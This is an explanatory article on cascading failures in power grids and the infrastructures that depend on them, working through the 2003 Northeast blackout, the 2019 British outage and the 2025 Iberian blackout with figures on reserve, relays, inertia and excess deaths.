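# Cascading failures in interdependent infrastructure networks

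## What are cascading failures and interdependent infrastructures?

In a cascading failure, the loss of some parts of a system causes the loss of others, step by step. For example, a power line overheats and disconnects, the power it carried shifts to other lines, and one of those overheats too. Most very large blackouts happen this way, including the one that left an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power in August 2003. Infrastructures also depend on one another. Water pumps need electricity, many power stations need cooling water, and the operators of both need communications, so a cascade that starts in one system can spread to another.

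*Cascading Network Failure in Power Grid Blackouts* (Dobson, 2015) defines a cascade as "a sequence of dependent events that successively weaken the power system". Dobson argues that dependence makes long sequences of failures likely enough to matter, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. If five particular power lines each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail that day is 1 in 10 billion, too small to plan for. If instead each line's failure gives the next line an even chance of failing, the chance of losing all five rises to about 1 in 1,600. Dobson argues that large blackouts are rare but are not "perfect storms", and that they should be expected occasionally.

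### How a power grid works

A power grid is a mesh of high-voltage lines that connects power stations to the places that use their power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official 2004 report on the previous year's blackout, describes two physical facts that make a grid hard to run. First, grids can store little electricity, so generators have to produce it at the instant customers use it. Second, operators cannot choose which lines the power takes without control devices that are too expensive for general use. Alternating current takes every available path from the generators to the customers and divides among the paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to the current, so a path with half the impedance carries twice the power. When a line drops out, its power shifts at once to all the remaining paths, even if they lack the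 capacity to carry it. The operators' main remedy is to change how much each power station produces.

Frequency shows whether supply and demand balance. All the generators in a North American grid turn in step, at a rate that gives 60 cycles of alternating current per second (50 in Europe). A surplus of generation pushes the frequency up and a shortage pulls it down. Small variations are normal, but a large deviation causes vibrations that can damage turbine blades. If the frequency falls very low, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding.

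Each line and machine has its own limits. A line that carries too much power heats up, expands, and sags. If it sags close enough to a tree, current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. To prevent damage, engineers fit protective relays, devices that disconnect a line or machine when its readings pass a set limit. But a relay protects only one piece of equipment. When it disconnects a line, the power that line was carrying shifts to other lines and can push them over their limits.

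Whether that happens depends on margin, the spare capacity a system has at a given moment to absorb a further loss. Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts into a city, 300 on each, and each can safely carry 500. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 each and the city still gets its full supply, but the margin on each remaining line has shrunk from 200 megawatts to 50. In generation, the margin is called reserve, which is generation or demand reduction that operators hold ready to replace a sudden loss of power. The *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) from NERC, the body that sets North American grid standards, uses "contingency" for the unexpected failure of a system element such as a generator, line or circuit breaker.

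All of these pieces were present on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, traces the collapse second by second. The problem was voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, which, like frequency, has to stay within a set range. Generators can help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields. Voltage in Spain was rising fast when, at 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and one second after that 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces. Each loss removed generators that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more generators reached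 the level at which they disconnect. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

Spain's rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal. That left little margin for rising voltage, because 435 was close to the level at which generators disconnect. Load shedding, which disconnects customers to make up for a shortage of power, started automatically in both countries but could not stop the collapse. The original problem was too much voltage, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage.

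### Networks as nodes and links

Mathematical work on cascades leaves out most of this engineering detail and keeps the pattern of connections. The things in a network are called nodes, and the connections between them are called links. A node's degree is the number of links it has.

In a small power grid of ten substations, A has lines to B, C and D. D also has a line to E, and E has lines to F, G and H. I and J are connected only to each other. E has the highest degree, or number of links, at four, while D has a degree of two. Substations A to H form a single connected cluster, since each can be reached from any other by following the lines. Network scientists call a cluster that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes the giant component, although strictly the term applies to very large networks, where such a cluster keeps its share as the network grows. Losing B does little harm because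 the other seven substations in the cluster stay connected. Losing D splits the cluster into a group of three and a group of four. The damage from a failure therefore depends on the node's position in the network as well as its degree.

Connection is a crude measure of whether a grid works, because a connected group of substations has no power if it doesn't include a power station. But the measure is easy to calculate, and it can be extended to more than one network. If substation D needs instructions from a telephone exchange, and the exchange needs electricity from D, the two are joined by a different kind of link, and losing either can disable the other. Networks are interdependent when parts of each need parts of the other to work.

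### Kinds of dependence and kinds of failure

The usual classification of these links comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*. They define interdependency as a two-way relationship, in which the state of each infrastructure influences or correlates with the state of the other. Kröger (2010) gives an everyday example in which pipelines supply gas to a power station, whose electricity drives the compressors that move gas through the pipelines. *Interdependency*, an entry in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, quotes the 2001 definition and says that such mutual dependence "seldom occurs!", which seems too strong given everyday cases like Kröger's.

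Kröger's example is a physical interdependence, in which one infrastructure uses the material output of another. In a lecture at the Politecnico di Milano, Clavijo Mesa (2026) describes another case, the 2021 winter storm in Texas. Failures in the power grid disrupted both the water and gas systems, and the disaster affected 5.2 million homes.

In a cyber interdependence, information passes between the infrastructures. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly give the example of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite, whose failure in 1998 cut off service to most pagers in the United States, including those that hospitals used to reach doctors.

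Geographic interdependence differs from the other types because neither infrastructure has to supply the other with anything. They are in the same place, so one event can damage both. For example, a sinkhole under a street can break both the water main and the gas main. If the gas catches fire, firefighters have no water to put it out.

Logical interdependence covers all the remaining links between infrastructures. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, trace it to human decisions and complain that analysts use it as a catch-all for "human factors" they rarely study. The California power crisis of 2000 and 2001, which Rinaldi and his co-authors also cite, is a good example. Wholesale electricity prices soared while regulators held down what the big utilities could charge their customers. The utilities ran out of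 credit, and suppliers became reluctant to sell to them. The trouble spread between finance and electricity through prices and contracts, and didn't need physical damage to do so.

*Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, which Peerenboom co-wrote with Gillette, Fisher and others, distinguishes cascading, escalating and common-cause failures. In that paper, a cascading failure is one in which a disruption in one infrastructure causes a disruption in a second, as when the Texas blackouts interrupted the water supply. Dobson's usage is broader and also covers cascades that stay within the power grid. The broader usage is better for most purposes, because the Spanish generators brought one another down in the same way that a power grid can bring down a water system.

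An escalating failure is a disruption that worsens another disruption it did not cause. Gillette and colleagues give the example of a broken water pipeline that takes longer to repair because a failure in the transport system delays spare parts and repair crews.

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail from a shared cause, without one bringing down another. Clavijo Mesa notes that the 2024 floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul caused power outages, road closures and airport shutdowns. Real disasters rarely stay in one category. Closed roads also slow the crews restoring power, so a common-cause failure can become an escalating one within hours.

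Cascades and common causes both produce correlated failures, meaning failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A storm that comes one day in 1,600 and knocks down all five lines in the earlier example yields the same odds as the chain reaction did, so knowing how often the lines fail together is not enough to distinguish the two. In a cascade, the second part would have kept working if the first had not failed, whereas a common cause would have brought it down anyway. This difference affects which protections work. A water plant with its own generator is safe from a cascade that starts in the power grid, but the generator is no help if the flood that blacks out the city also fills the generator room.

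### Failures together and apart

Two failures are simultaneous when they occur within one recovery time of each other. Recovery time is the time a system needs after a failure to repair the part or otherwise restore its margin, which can be seconds or weeks. It is a better measure of simultaneity than a fixed interval because what matters is the state of the system when the second failure occurs.

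Restoring margin is often much quicker than repair. A fallen power line may stay down for days, but operators can adjust the power stations so that the grid could withstand another loss. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American rules gave them 30 minutes to do this as part of the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major element. The margin should therefore be restored if a second line fails two hours after the first, but it may not be if the second fails after ten minutes.

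In Spain, the recovery time was too long even though the crisis had been building for minutes. ENTSO-E reports that only about 58% of the capacity of the country's shunt reactors, which hold voltage down, was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

Other systems recover far more slowly, but also have longer before they need to recover. Gillette and colleagues contrast tight links with loose ones. An electric water pump stops as soon as the power does, whereas a treatment plant with a large stock of chlorine can keep working through a short interruption in deliveries. Suppose the stock lasts ten days, and deliveries stop twice for six days each time. If the stoppages are months apart, the plant never runs out. If they are only a day apart, the plant can't refill its tanks in time and runs out during the second stoppage, so the two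 stoppages are effectively simultaneous for this plant even though they began a week apart. The example also illustrates the same paper's more general point that the harm from an outage does not usually grow in proportion to its length.

The three power lines into the city show the same thing. If two of them fail ten minutes apart, all 900 megawatts shift to the last line, its relay disconnects it, and the city loses its whole outside supply. If the same two lines fail a day apart, operators start 400 megawatts of reserve inside the city after the first failure, and the flow on the lines falls to 500. When the second line fails, the last one carries 500 megawatts, which is just within its limit, and nobody loses power. This raises the question of when the same number of failures does more damage together than apart.

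For the city, the time between the two failures matters only if each line can carry at least 450 megawatts but less than 900, and the city has enough reserve to reduce the flow to what one line can carry. If each line could carry 900 megawatts, the two failures would be harmless even if they happened together. If each could carry less than 450, the first failure would overload both remaining lines, so spacing out the failures would not help. This range is harder to calculate for a real grid, which has thousands of lines, with limits that change with the weather and flows that change with demand.

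## How did the 2003 blackout spread from Ohio to eight states and Ontario?

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the power grid around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio deteriorated for an hour without its operators knowing. About seven minutes after the failures spread beyond Ohio, parts of eight states and most of Ontario had no electricity. Some places in the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada lost 18.9 million hours of work.

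The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that at 15:05 the grid could still have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 elements, and concluded that no earlier electrical condition directly caused the blackout. But the grid had little margin left. At 13:31, FirstEnergy, the utility that ran northern Ohio's grid, had lost a large generator on the shore of Lake Erie. The generator was under strain from supporting the local voltage, and its protection system shut it down. FirstEnergy replaced the power with imports, which met about a fifth of its demand by 15:00 and increased the load on the lines into Cleveland.

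### An hour without alarms

At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind it, and at 14:41 the server running it failed. The system automatically moved every program to a backup server, a safeguard against hardware failure. But the alarm program was transferred in its stalled state, so the fault moved with it, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

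The control system went on collecting accurate measurements, so an operator who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the screens manually. But FirstEnergy had no system to warn operators of an alarm failure, and they assumed that nothing had changed because they received no alarms. The computer staff did receive automatic pages about the servers. The alarms still did not work after the staff restarted the main server at 15:08, but the staff never asked the control room about them.

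The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which monitored the grid across FirstEnergy's region, should also have caught the problem, but it lost its view of the grid on the same afternoon as FirstEnergy, for unrelated reasons. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole network from scattered measurements. At 12:15 the program gave a bad result because its data omitted a line outage. An analyst corrected the data but forgot to switch the program back to automatic before going to lunch. A different outage missing from the data then kept the program from working until 15:41.

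The first of FirstEnergy's major lines failed at 15:05:41, when the Harding-Chamberlin line, one of several 345-kilovolt lines that brought power into Cleveland from the south, short-circuited through a tree that had grown too tall. The line was carrying only 44% of its limit, so it had not sagged unusually low. Its power moved to the three remaining southern lines, mostly to Hanna-Juniper. From then on, FirstEnergy was in breach of the N-1 rule, because losing one more line could overload another.

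The Hanna-Juniper line, now hotter and hanging lower, also touched a tree at 15:32:03, while loaded to 88% of its limit. More than 1,200 megavolt-amperes (roughly equivalent to megawatts here) shifted to other routes. The flow on the Star-South Canton line jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal limit, still within its higher emergency limit. That line had already touched a tree and reconnected itself at 14:27. After further tree contacts, it disconnected for good at 15:41:35.

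These three losses were partly a common-cause failure and partly a cascade. The task force describes FirstEnergy's neglected trees as the common cause, and proper trimming would have kept all three lines in service. But each loss also pushed more current through the remaining lines, which heated them and made them sag towards the branches.

The Hanna-Juniper line failed 26 minutes after the Harding-Chamberlin line, within the 30 minutes that operators had to restore the grid's margin. Even alert operators who met that deadline might have acted too late for the second line. They would then have had to act within another ten minutes, before the third failed.

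FirstEnergy's operators had several clues that their system was in trouble. American Electric Power, the neighbouring utility, telephoned at 14:32 and again at 15:19 to say that the Star-South Canton line had disconnected briefly, but the operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue the matter. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about abnormal readings. A crew of tree trimmers saw the Hanna-Juniper contact but reported it as a fault on a different line. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that "we've got something seriously sick." At 15:56 the control-room operators still thought that the main trouble was in American Electric Power's territory.

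### The loss of the Sammis-Star line

After three of the big lines failed, power for Cleveland and Akron shifted onto the smaller 138-kilovolt network beneath them. Those lines overloaded, sagged, and touched objects below, including trees and local power lines. Sixteen of them eventually failed, and customers using about 600 megawatts in and around Akron lost power. One line, Dale-West Canton, carried between 160% and 180% of its normal limit for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55.

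When a lower-voltage line disconnected, its power shifted back up to the 345-kilovolt network and pushed the Sammis-Star line, the last such route into northern Ohio from the southeast, above 120% of its limit. Sammis-Star disconnected two seconds later, at 16:05:57, without having touched anything.

A protective relay responded to the overload on the Sammis-Star line as if it were a short circuit. The usual relay on a high-voltage line divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally indicates a fault. Each relay checks for faults within several distances, called zones. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line, and the relay acts at once on a fault there. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end of the line as a backup in case the relays there fail, and the relay waits a second or two before acting. On Sammis-Star, the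 current was so high and the voltage so low that the result fell within the zone 3 range, so the relay, working as designed, disconnected a line that was still delivering power.

The task force judged that this was the last moment at which anyone could have prevented the wider blackout. Its modelling indicated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total, would have saved the line. Before the third big line failed at 15:41, cutting between 500 and 1,000 megawatts might have been enough. FirstEnergy had no system to shed load automatically when voltage fell, and its operators did not try to shed it manually.

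It is less clear how long the opportunity lasted. According to the same report, even a large load shed might have been too late by 15:46, which is hard to reconcile with a deadline of 16:05:57. Manual load shedding has worked elsewhere, though. On 2 July 1996 a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and set off a blackout that affected two million people across the western states. Similar conditions returned the next day, but an operator contained the disturbance by disconnecting customers as the voltage around Boise began to fall.

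### Seven minutes

After the Sammis-Star line tripped, northern Ohio could still draw power from western and southwestern Ohio, from Pennsylvania along the southern shore of Lake Erie, and from Michigan. For three minutes the grid settled into a new balance after each loss. Then, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, relays disconnected the two lines that carried power from southern and western Ohio. The flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's territory jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts.

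That put the burden on Michigan's own lines. At 16:10:36, three lines carrying power across the state towards Detroit disconnected in less than a second, and the last two had disconnected by 16:10:38.4. Engineers had set the zone 2 relays on some of these lines to reach as far as zone 3, but with no delay. At 16:10:38.6, the line along Lake Erie's southern shore disconnected as well.

Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit now had only one route left to the rest of the eastern grid, and it ran around Lake Erie. Power surged from Pennsylvania into New York, across Ontario and into Michigan. The flow from Ontario to Michigan jumped from around 300 megawatts to 3,700 almost at once.

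Until the surge, lines had mostly failed because they carried too much power for too long. The surge caused a different kind of failure, in which large groups of generators fall out of step and power swings back and forth between them. The links between Detroit and Toledo failed at about 16:10:40, leaving Cleveland and Toledo on their own. Detroit suddenly had more generation than it needed, and the flow at the Ontario border reversed to 2,100 megawatts the other way, a change of 5,800 megawatts in about half a second.

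Relays along the border between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the power swings as if they were short circuits and disconnected the lines. Long lines disconnected first because their relays are set to treat a wider range of readings as possible faults, which makes a power swing more likely to trip them. At 16:10:45 the last major link, from New Jersey into New York, disconnected. The Northeast, which had been importing power before the cascade began, was now an electrical island, cut off from the rest of the eastern grid.

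The shortage pulled the frequency down. Automatic load shedding disconnected customers across the region, but the island was breaking into smaller pieces at the same time. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, shed more than 40% of its load, but the system still collapsed. Ontario shed about 7,800 megawatts in two steps before most of the province lost power at 16:11:58. Many generators worsened the shortage by disconnecting too soon, because their owners had not coordinated the protection settings with the load shedding. By 16:13 at least 508 generating units had shut down, 431 of them after the islands formed.

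The failures stopped where the swings became too weak to trigger relays. Swings fade with distance, and the dense high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed much of what reached them. Some disconnections also protected the areas behind them. Most of New England, which had been exporting power to New York, separated with slightly more generation than it needed and kept its power. An island in western New York kept supplying about 5,700 megawatts of demand. Quebec's grid connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which shielded it from the swings in frequency.

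In the hour before Sammis-Star failed, operators had time to act but did not know they needed to. Between 16:10:36 and 16:13, thousands of events took place on the grid, too quickly for any operator to understand the situation or choose a response. The task force's investigators also looked for an automatic scheme that could have disconnected one region before the surge arrived. They found no signal that would have triggered it in time, and thought the separation itself might have caused damaging swings.

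### Would slower relays have prevented it?

Between the loss of Sammis-Star and 16:10:38.6, zone 3 relays and zone 2 relays with a similar reach disconnected another thirteen important lines. The task force suggested that, had the relays not acted, each line could perhaps have carried its overload for 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something, as Dale-West Canton had done. The decline might then have lasted 15 minutes to an hour, with the grid settling after each loss, and operators might have recognised the danger and shed load.

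Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it, and FirstEnergy had just let an hour pass without acting. The next hour might have gone better, because MISO's tools were fully working again by 16:04, and both American Electric Power and PJM, the neighbouring grid operator, already knew about serious overloads. But a control room that had never trained for such an emergency would still have had to black out a large part of Cleveland on purpose. I think more time would have given operators only a chance of preventing the wider blackout, and the task force itself says only that action was "possible".

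An automatic scheme would have been more likely to work, although the report is inconsistent about this too. It says in one place that after 16:05:57 the relays acted too fast for any human or automatic intervention to help, but in another that automatic load shedding in response to low voltage, had FirstEnergy installed it, might have acted by 16:09:06 and relieved the overloads that spread the cascade. The second claim fits the timeline better, because such schemes act within seconds and the grid was still settling after each loss.

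The task force is firm that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly widened it and sped it up. The relays were also a shared weakness, because utilities in Ohio and Michigan had chosen settings that made sense for one line at a time but disconnected many lines within minutes of each other under the same stress.

The first big lines failed because of trees, and the blackout later spread across the Northeast because generators fell out of step. Voltage was unstable during that spread but did not cause it. The task force rejects the popular explanation that the blackout was a voltage collapse, in which falling voltage reduces the supply of reactive power, which lowers the voltage further until equipment starts to shut down. Around Cleveland, the supply of reactive power was barely sufficient, and voltage dropped after each line loss but then held steady until the next one.

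The task force still lists FirstEnergy's failure to study its own voltage problems among the causes, along with its operators' ignorance of the state of their grid, its overgrown trees, and weak support from the regional organisations. Because compliance with reliability standards had been voluntary, the task force's leading recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties. Its account of the last two minutes is less certain than the rest. The computer model had reproduced events only up to 16:10:40 when the report came out, and the investigators called their explanations of what followed their best hypotheses.

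### Water, transport, telephones and health

The power failure quickly disabled other services. Water systems in several cities lost pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water. Electric commuter trains stopped, and airports across the region closed. Telephone networks mostly kept running, but a rush of calls overloaded some circuits, and some mobile phone sites lost power.

In New York City, the blackout was particularly hard on people in tall buildings. Buildings of more than six floors rely on electric pumps to lift their water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, so people upstairs could lose their water, refrigerator and lift at once. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of a later outage in Tokyo, reports that rescuers freed people from lifts about 800 times during the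 2003 blackout.

Hospitals in New York City had to take in people whose medical equipment at home had stopped working. Prezant, Clair and colleagues, in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, examined emergency calls across the city and admissions at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. They found a significant increase in calls for breathing and heart problems, and traced hospital visits to the failure of respiratory devices. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* estimates that 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods.

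Few of the deaths caused by the blackout would have been recognized as such at the time. To estimate them, Anderson and Bell (2012) built a statistical model of daily deaths in New York City from 1987 to 2005 that accounted for weather, season and long-term trends. They compared deaths on 14 and 15 August 2003 with the number expected on similar days without a blackout. Accidental deaths were 122% higher than expected (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease were 25% higher (12% to 41%), a total of about 90 extra deaths.

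The interval for accidents is very wide because a city has few accidental deaths in any two days. The result for disease is more precise, and disease probably accounts for most of the total, since it kills far more people than accidents do. The risk of death stayed elevated for the rest of the month, as *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* notes in comparing the New York result with its own. If the blackout had only hastened the deaths of people who would have died within days, deaths should have dipped below normal soon afterwards.

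The bigger limitation is that Anderson and Bell studied one blackout in one city, with no similar city that kept its power for comparison. A paper that cites them compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that did not. Residents of the homes without power had about 25% higher odds of dying within a week. Nursing home residents are a frailer population and the disaster was different, but the finding makes a real effect in New York more believable.

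Why people died is less certain. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports that people aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable. It lists the explanations researchers have suggested: people had to climb stairs and walk home, ambulances took longer to arrive, and pharmacies closed. Heat and air pollution may also have contributed.

The 2025 blackout in Spain gives a rough comparison. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 extra deaths across the country over three days, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The increase was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, at 94 extra deaths. Counts of deaths that officials tie directly to a blackout therefore probably miss most of the harm, though nobody can say precisely how much.

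### Did the other failures feed back into the grid?

Almost all of this damage spread from the grid to the systems that depended on it. Pumps, trains, lifts and breathing machines stopped because they had no electricity, and there is no evidence that their stopping brought down any more of the grid. It is also unlikely, because the cascade was over by 16:13, before water shortages or overloaded telephone exchanges could have had much effect on power stations.

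FirstEnergy's computers are an example of dependence in the opposite direction, since the grid needed them and they failed. But the alarm software stalled at 14:14, 13 minutes before the first of the company's big lines touched a tree and almost an hour before one failed for good, so the line failures cannot have caused the stall. In true feedback, the loss of power would have disabled the control systems, and their loss would then have caused further loss of power.

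Many power stations draw electricity from the grid to run their own pumps and cooling. During the 2003 blackout, at least 17 generating units reported shutting down for a group of reasons that included losing the line that supplied their own equipment. Each shutdown left the grid shorter of power, which put the remaining stations at greater risk.

There may also have been some feedback through the fuel supply. Sixteen gas turbines in New York, totaling about 400 megawatts, reportedly lost their fuel. This would be a loop between two infrastructures if the blackout had stopped the compressors that moved their gas, but the task force did not establish the cause. Nor could it say how common either kind of loop was, because investigators got no useful explanation for 40% of the generators that shut down during or after the cascade. The 2003 blackout is therefore good evidence that a cascade can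 spread quickly through one network and disable others that depend on it, but poor evidence that failures pass back and forth between networks. Researchers have more often illustrated that claim with the blackout in Italy the following month.

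## Why can a grid survive failures one at a time but not together?

Northern Ohio's grid kept working when its first big line failed in August 2003. But nobody adjusted it afterwards, so it went into each later failure with less margin than before. The rules for running a grid assume that operators have time to act between one failure and the next. Operators had too little time in Great Britain on 9 August 2019 and in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

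### What the N-1 rule requires

After each loss, operators adjust the grid until it can withstand one more, as the N-1 rule requires. They raise the output of some power stations, lower that of others, and switch lines in or out.

Engineers write N-1-1 for two losses with an adjustment between them, and N-2 for two losses at once. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a North American standard that took effect in July 2023, treats the two cases very differently. It requires planners to simulate failures on a model of the future grid and, if the grid fails a required test, to plan a remedy, such as a new line.

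| What fails in the simulation | May planners cut off other customers to protect the grid? | Must the grid avoid a cascade? |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, line or transformer | No, with small exceptions | Yes |
| A generator, then (after adjustments) another generator, a line or a transformer | No, with small exceptions | Yes |
| A line or transformer, then (after adjustments) another line or transformer | Yes | Yes |
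| Two neighbouring lines on the same towers, at once | Yes | Yes |
| Any two generators, lines or transformers, with no time for adjustments | No limit | No, planners only study the case |

Customers who lose power because the failed equipment supplied them directly do not count against the grid in any of these cases. The small exceptions let planners in the United States cut off up to 75 megawatts of other demand after a public consultation.

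The rule for losing the same two generators therefore depends on when the second one fails. If it fails after operators have adjusted the grid, everyone else has to keep their power. If it fails before then, the standard does not require the grid to survive. Planners have to simulate the worst cases of this second type and, if a simulation ends in a cascade, evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to build anything.

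After a failure, operators must finish adjusting the grid while the remaining lines can still safely carry the extra load. If a line can withstand an overload for 30 minutes, a power station that takes an hour to start can't relieve it in time.

This arrangement makes sense if failures are independent. Suppose a grid loses a large generator once a week on average, at random times, and takes 15 minutes to restore its margin. A second loss would fall within those 15 minutes about once in 13 years. Shedding some load that rarely might be cheaper than building enough spare lines and power stations to withstand both losses.

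Many failures share a cause, and the standard only partly allows for this. It requires the grid to survive losing two lines on shared towers, which one accident can easily bring down together. For larger common causes, such as a wildfire, a cyberattack, or the failure of a gas pipeline that feeds several power stations, it only requires planners to study the effects, not to ensure that the grid would survive them.

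### How much reserve a grid holds

Britain's rules similarly require the grid operator to hold enough reserve to cover the largest loss of supply that a single credible fault could cause. After such a fault, the frequency, normally 50 hertz, must stay at or above 49.5 hertz or return there within 60 seconds.

The amount of reserve needed depends on which power stations are running. On 9 August 2019, the largest single risk was the loss of a group of three generators near Saltend, in northeast England, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's account of that day's power cuts, *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The operator had reduced the group's output to 969 megawatts and held reserve for a loss of 1,000. Holding more would have added to the cost of fast response and reserve, which had been £132 million in the financial year 2018/19.

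Continental Europe shares its fastest reserve across a much larger grid. European rules require it to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. This loss is known as the reference incident. The continent can therefore absorb some double failures. FAU (2025), an early analysis of the Iberian blackout from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, reports that the reserve takes 2 seconds to start and up to 30 seconds to deploy fully.

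The fast reserve stops the frequency from falling, but little of it is then left for another loss. Slower reserve has to return the frequency to normal within 15 minutes so that the fast reserve can go back on standby. If Europe lost 2,000 megawatts twice in five minutes, the total could exceed the fast reserve, even though that reserve could cover either loss alone. The same two losses an hour apart should cause little trouble.

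### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52:33, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, and the line was back in service within 20 seconds. Such strikes are routine, and power stations have to stay connected through them.

Hornsea 1, a large offshore wind farm, cut its output from 799 megawatts to 62 when its voltage controls became unstable. At the Little Barford gas power station, the control system shut down the steam turbine because its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. Some small generators on local networks also disconnected because the voltage disturbance triggered their protection systems.

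Ofgem's figures give the following sequence of losses before the grid started to disconnect customers. The running total uses the lower end of each estimate.

| When | What stopped | Megawatts lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about a second | Small generators | 150 | 150 |
| Within about a second | Hornsea 1 | 737 | 887 |
| Within about a second | Little Barford steam turbine | 244 | 1,131 |
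| As frequency fell quickly | More small generators | 350–430 | 1,481 |
| Over the next 30 seconds or so | Unexplained changes in supply and demand | 100 | 1,581 |
| After about a minute | First Little Barford gas turbine | 210 | 1,791 |
| At 49 hertz | Probably more small generators | 200 | 1,991 |

The grid had enough reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 megawatts, so it could have covered any one of the three losses at the large plants, which were 737, 244 and 210 megawatts. Together they came to 1,191 megawatts, too much for the reserve even if every small generator had kept running. The wind farm and the steam turbine alone accounted for 981 megawatts, just within the reserve, but the loss of the first group of small generators took the total past 1,000 in the first second.

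The margin was even smaller in practice because providers of the fastest response, due within 10 seconds, delivered 17% less than they should have. If the whole reserve fell short by the same proportion, it provided about 830 megawatts, enough to cover the loss of the wind farm but not the loss of both the wind farm and the steam turbine. Ofgem concluded that full delivery would not have prevented the power cuts, which is consistent with the totals.

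The reserve stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz after 25 seconds, and it recovered slightly to 49.2. Then, about a minute after the lightning, rising steam pressure at Little Barford shut down one of its two gas turbines, which had been supplying 210 megawatts. On an ordinary day, that loss would have used about a fifth of the reserve. But the operator had no time to replace the reserve used by the earlier losses, and the frequency started falling again.

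When the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, automatic load shedding disconnected 892 megawatts of demand and 1.15 million customers. The frequency rose back above 48.8 hertz within 200 milliseconds. Load shedding had already begun when staff at Little Barford shut down the second gas turbine, about a minute and a half after the lightning, removing another 187 megawatts of generation. The operator called on more reserve and restored the frequency to 50 hertz within five minutes. All customers had power again within 45 minutes, but disruption on the railways lasted longer because some trains had shut down automatically.

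Load shedding worked, but less efficiently than it should have. It cut demand on the main grid by only about 350 megawatts, because roughly 550 megawatts of small generation went offline at the same time.

### Why a large loss triggers more losses

The second group of small generators disconnected because the frequency fell too fast. Their protection treated a fall faster than 0.125 hertz per second as a sign that they had been cut off from the main grid, in which case continuing to run could be dangerous. How fast the frequency falls depends on how much generation is lost and how much energy the grid's spinning machines hold.

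When a generator disconnects, customers go on using as much power as before. For the first moments, before any reserve responds, the missing power comes out of the motion of the machines still connected, which slow down. This resistance to changes in speed is called inertia. The initial rate of change of frequency is:

rate of change = −(P × f) / (2 × E)

Here P is the power lost in megawatts, f is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. The 2 appears because stored energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. Doubling the power lost doubles the initial rate at which frequency falls.

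The limit on the Saltend generators allows a rough estimate of E for that afternoon. The operator had reduced their output so that losing them would not trip this protection. If 969 megawatts was exactly the loss that would produce a fall of 0.125 hertz per second, the spinning machines held about 194,000 megawatt-seconds. The formula then gives these initial rates:

| Sudden loss | Megawatts | Initial fall, hertz per second |
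|---|---|---|
| Little Barford steam turbine alone | 244 | 0.03 |
| Hornsea 1 alone | 737 | 0.10 |
| Hornsea 1 and the first small generators | 887 | 0.11 |
| All three | 1,131 | 0.15 |

Only the last is above the limit, which agrees with Ofgem's finding that the frequency fell faster than 0.125 hertz per second. On this estimate, if the steam turbine had tripped a few minutes later, the second group of small generators would have stayed connected. The combined loss exceeded the reserve and also added at least another 350 megawatts to the shortage.

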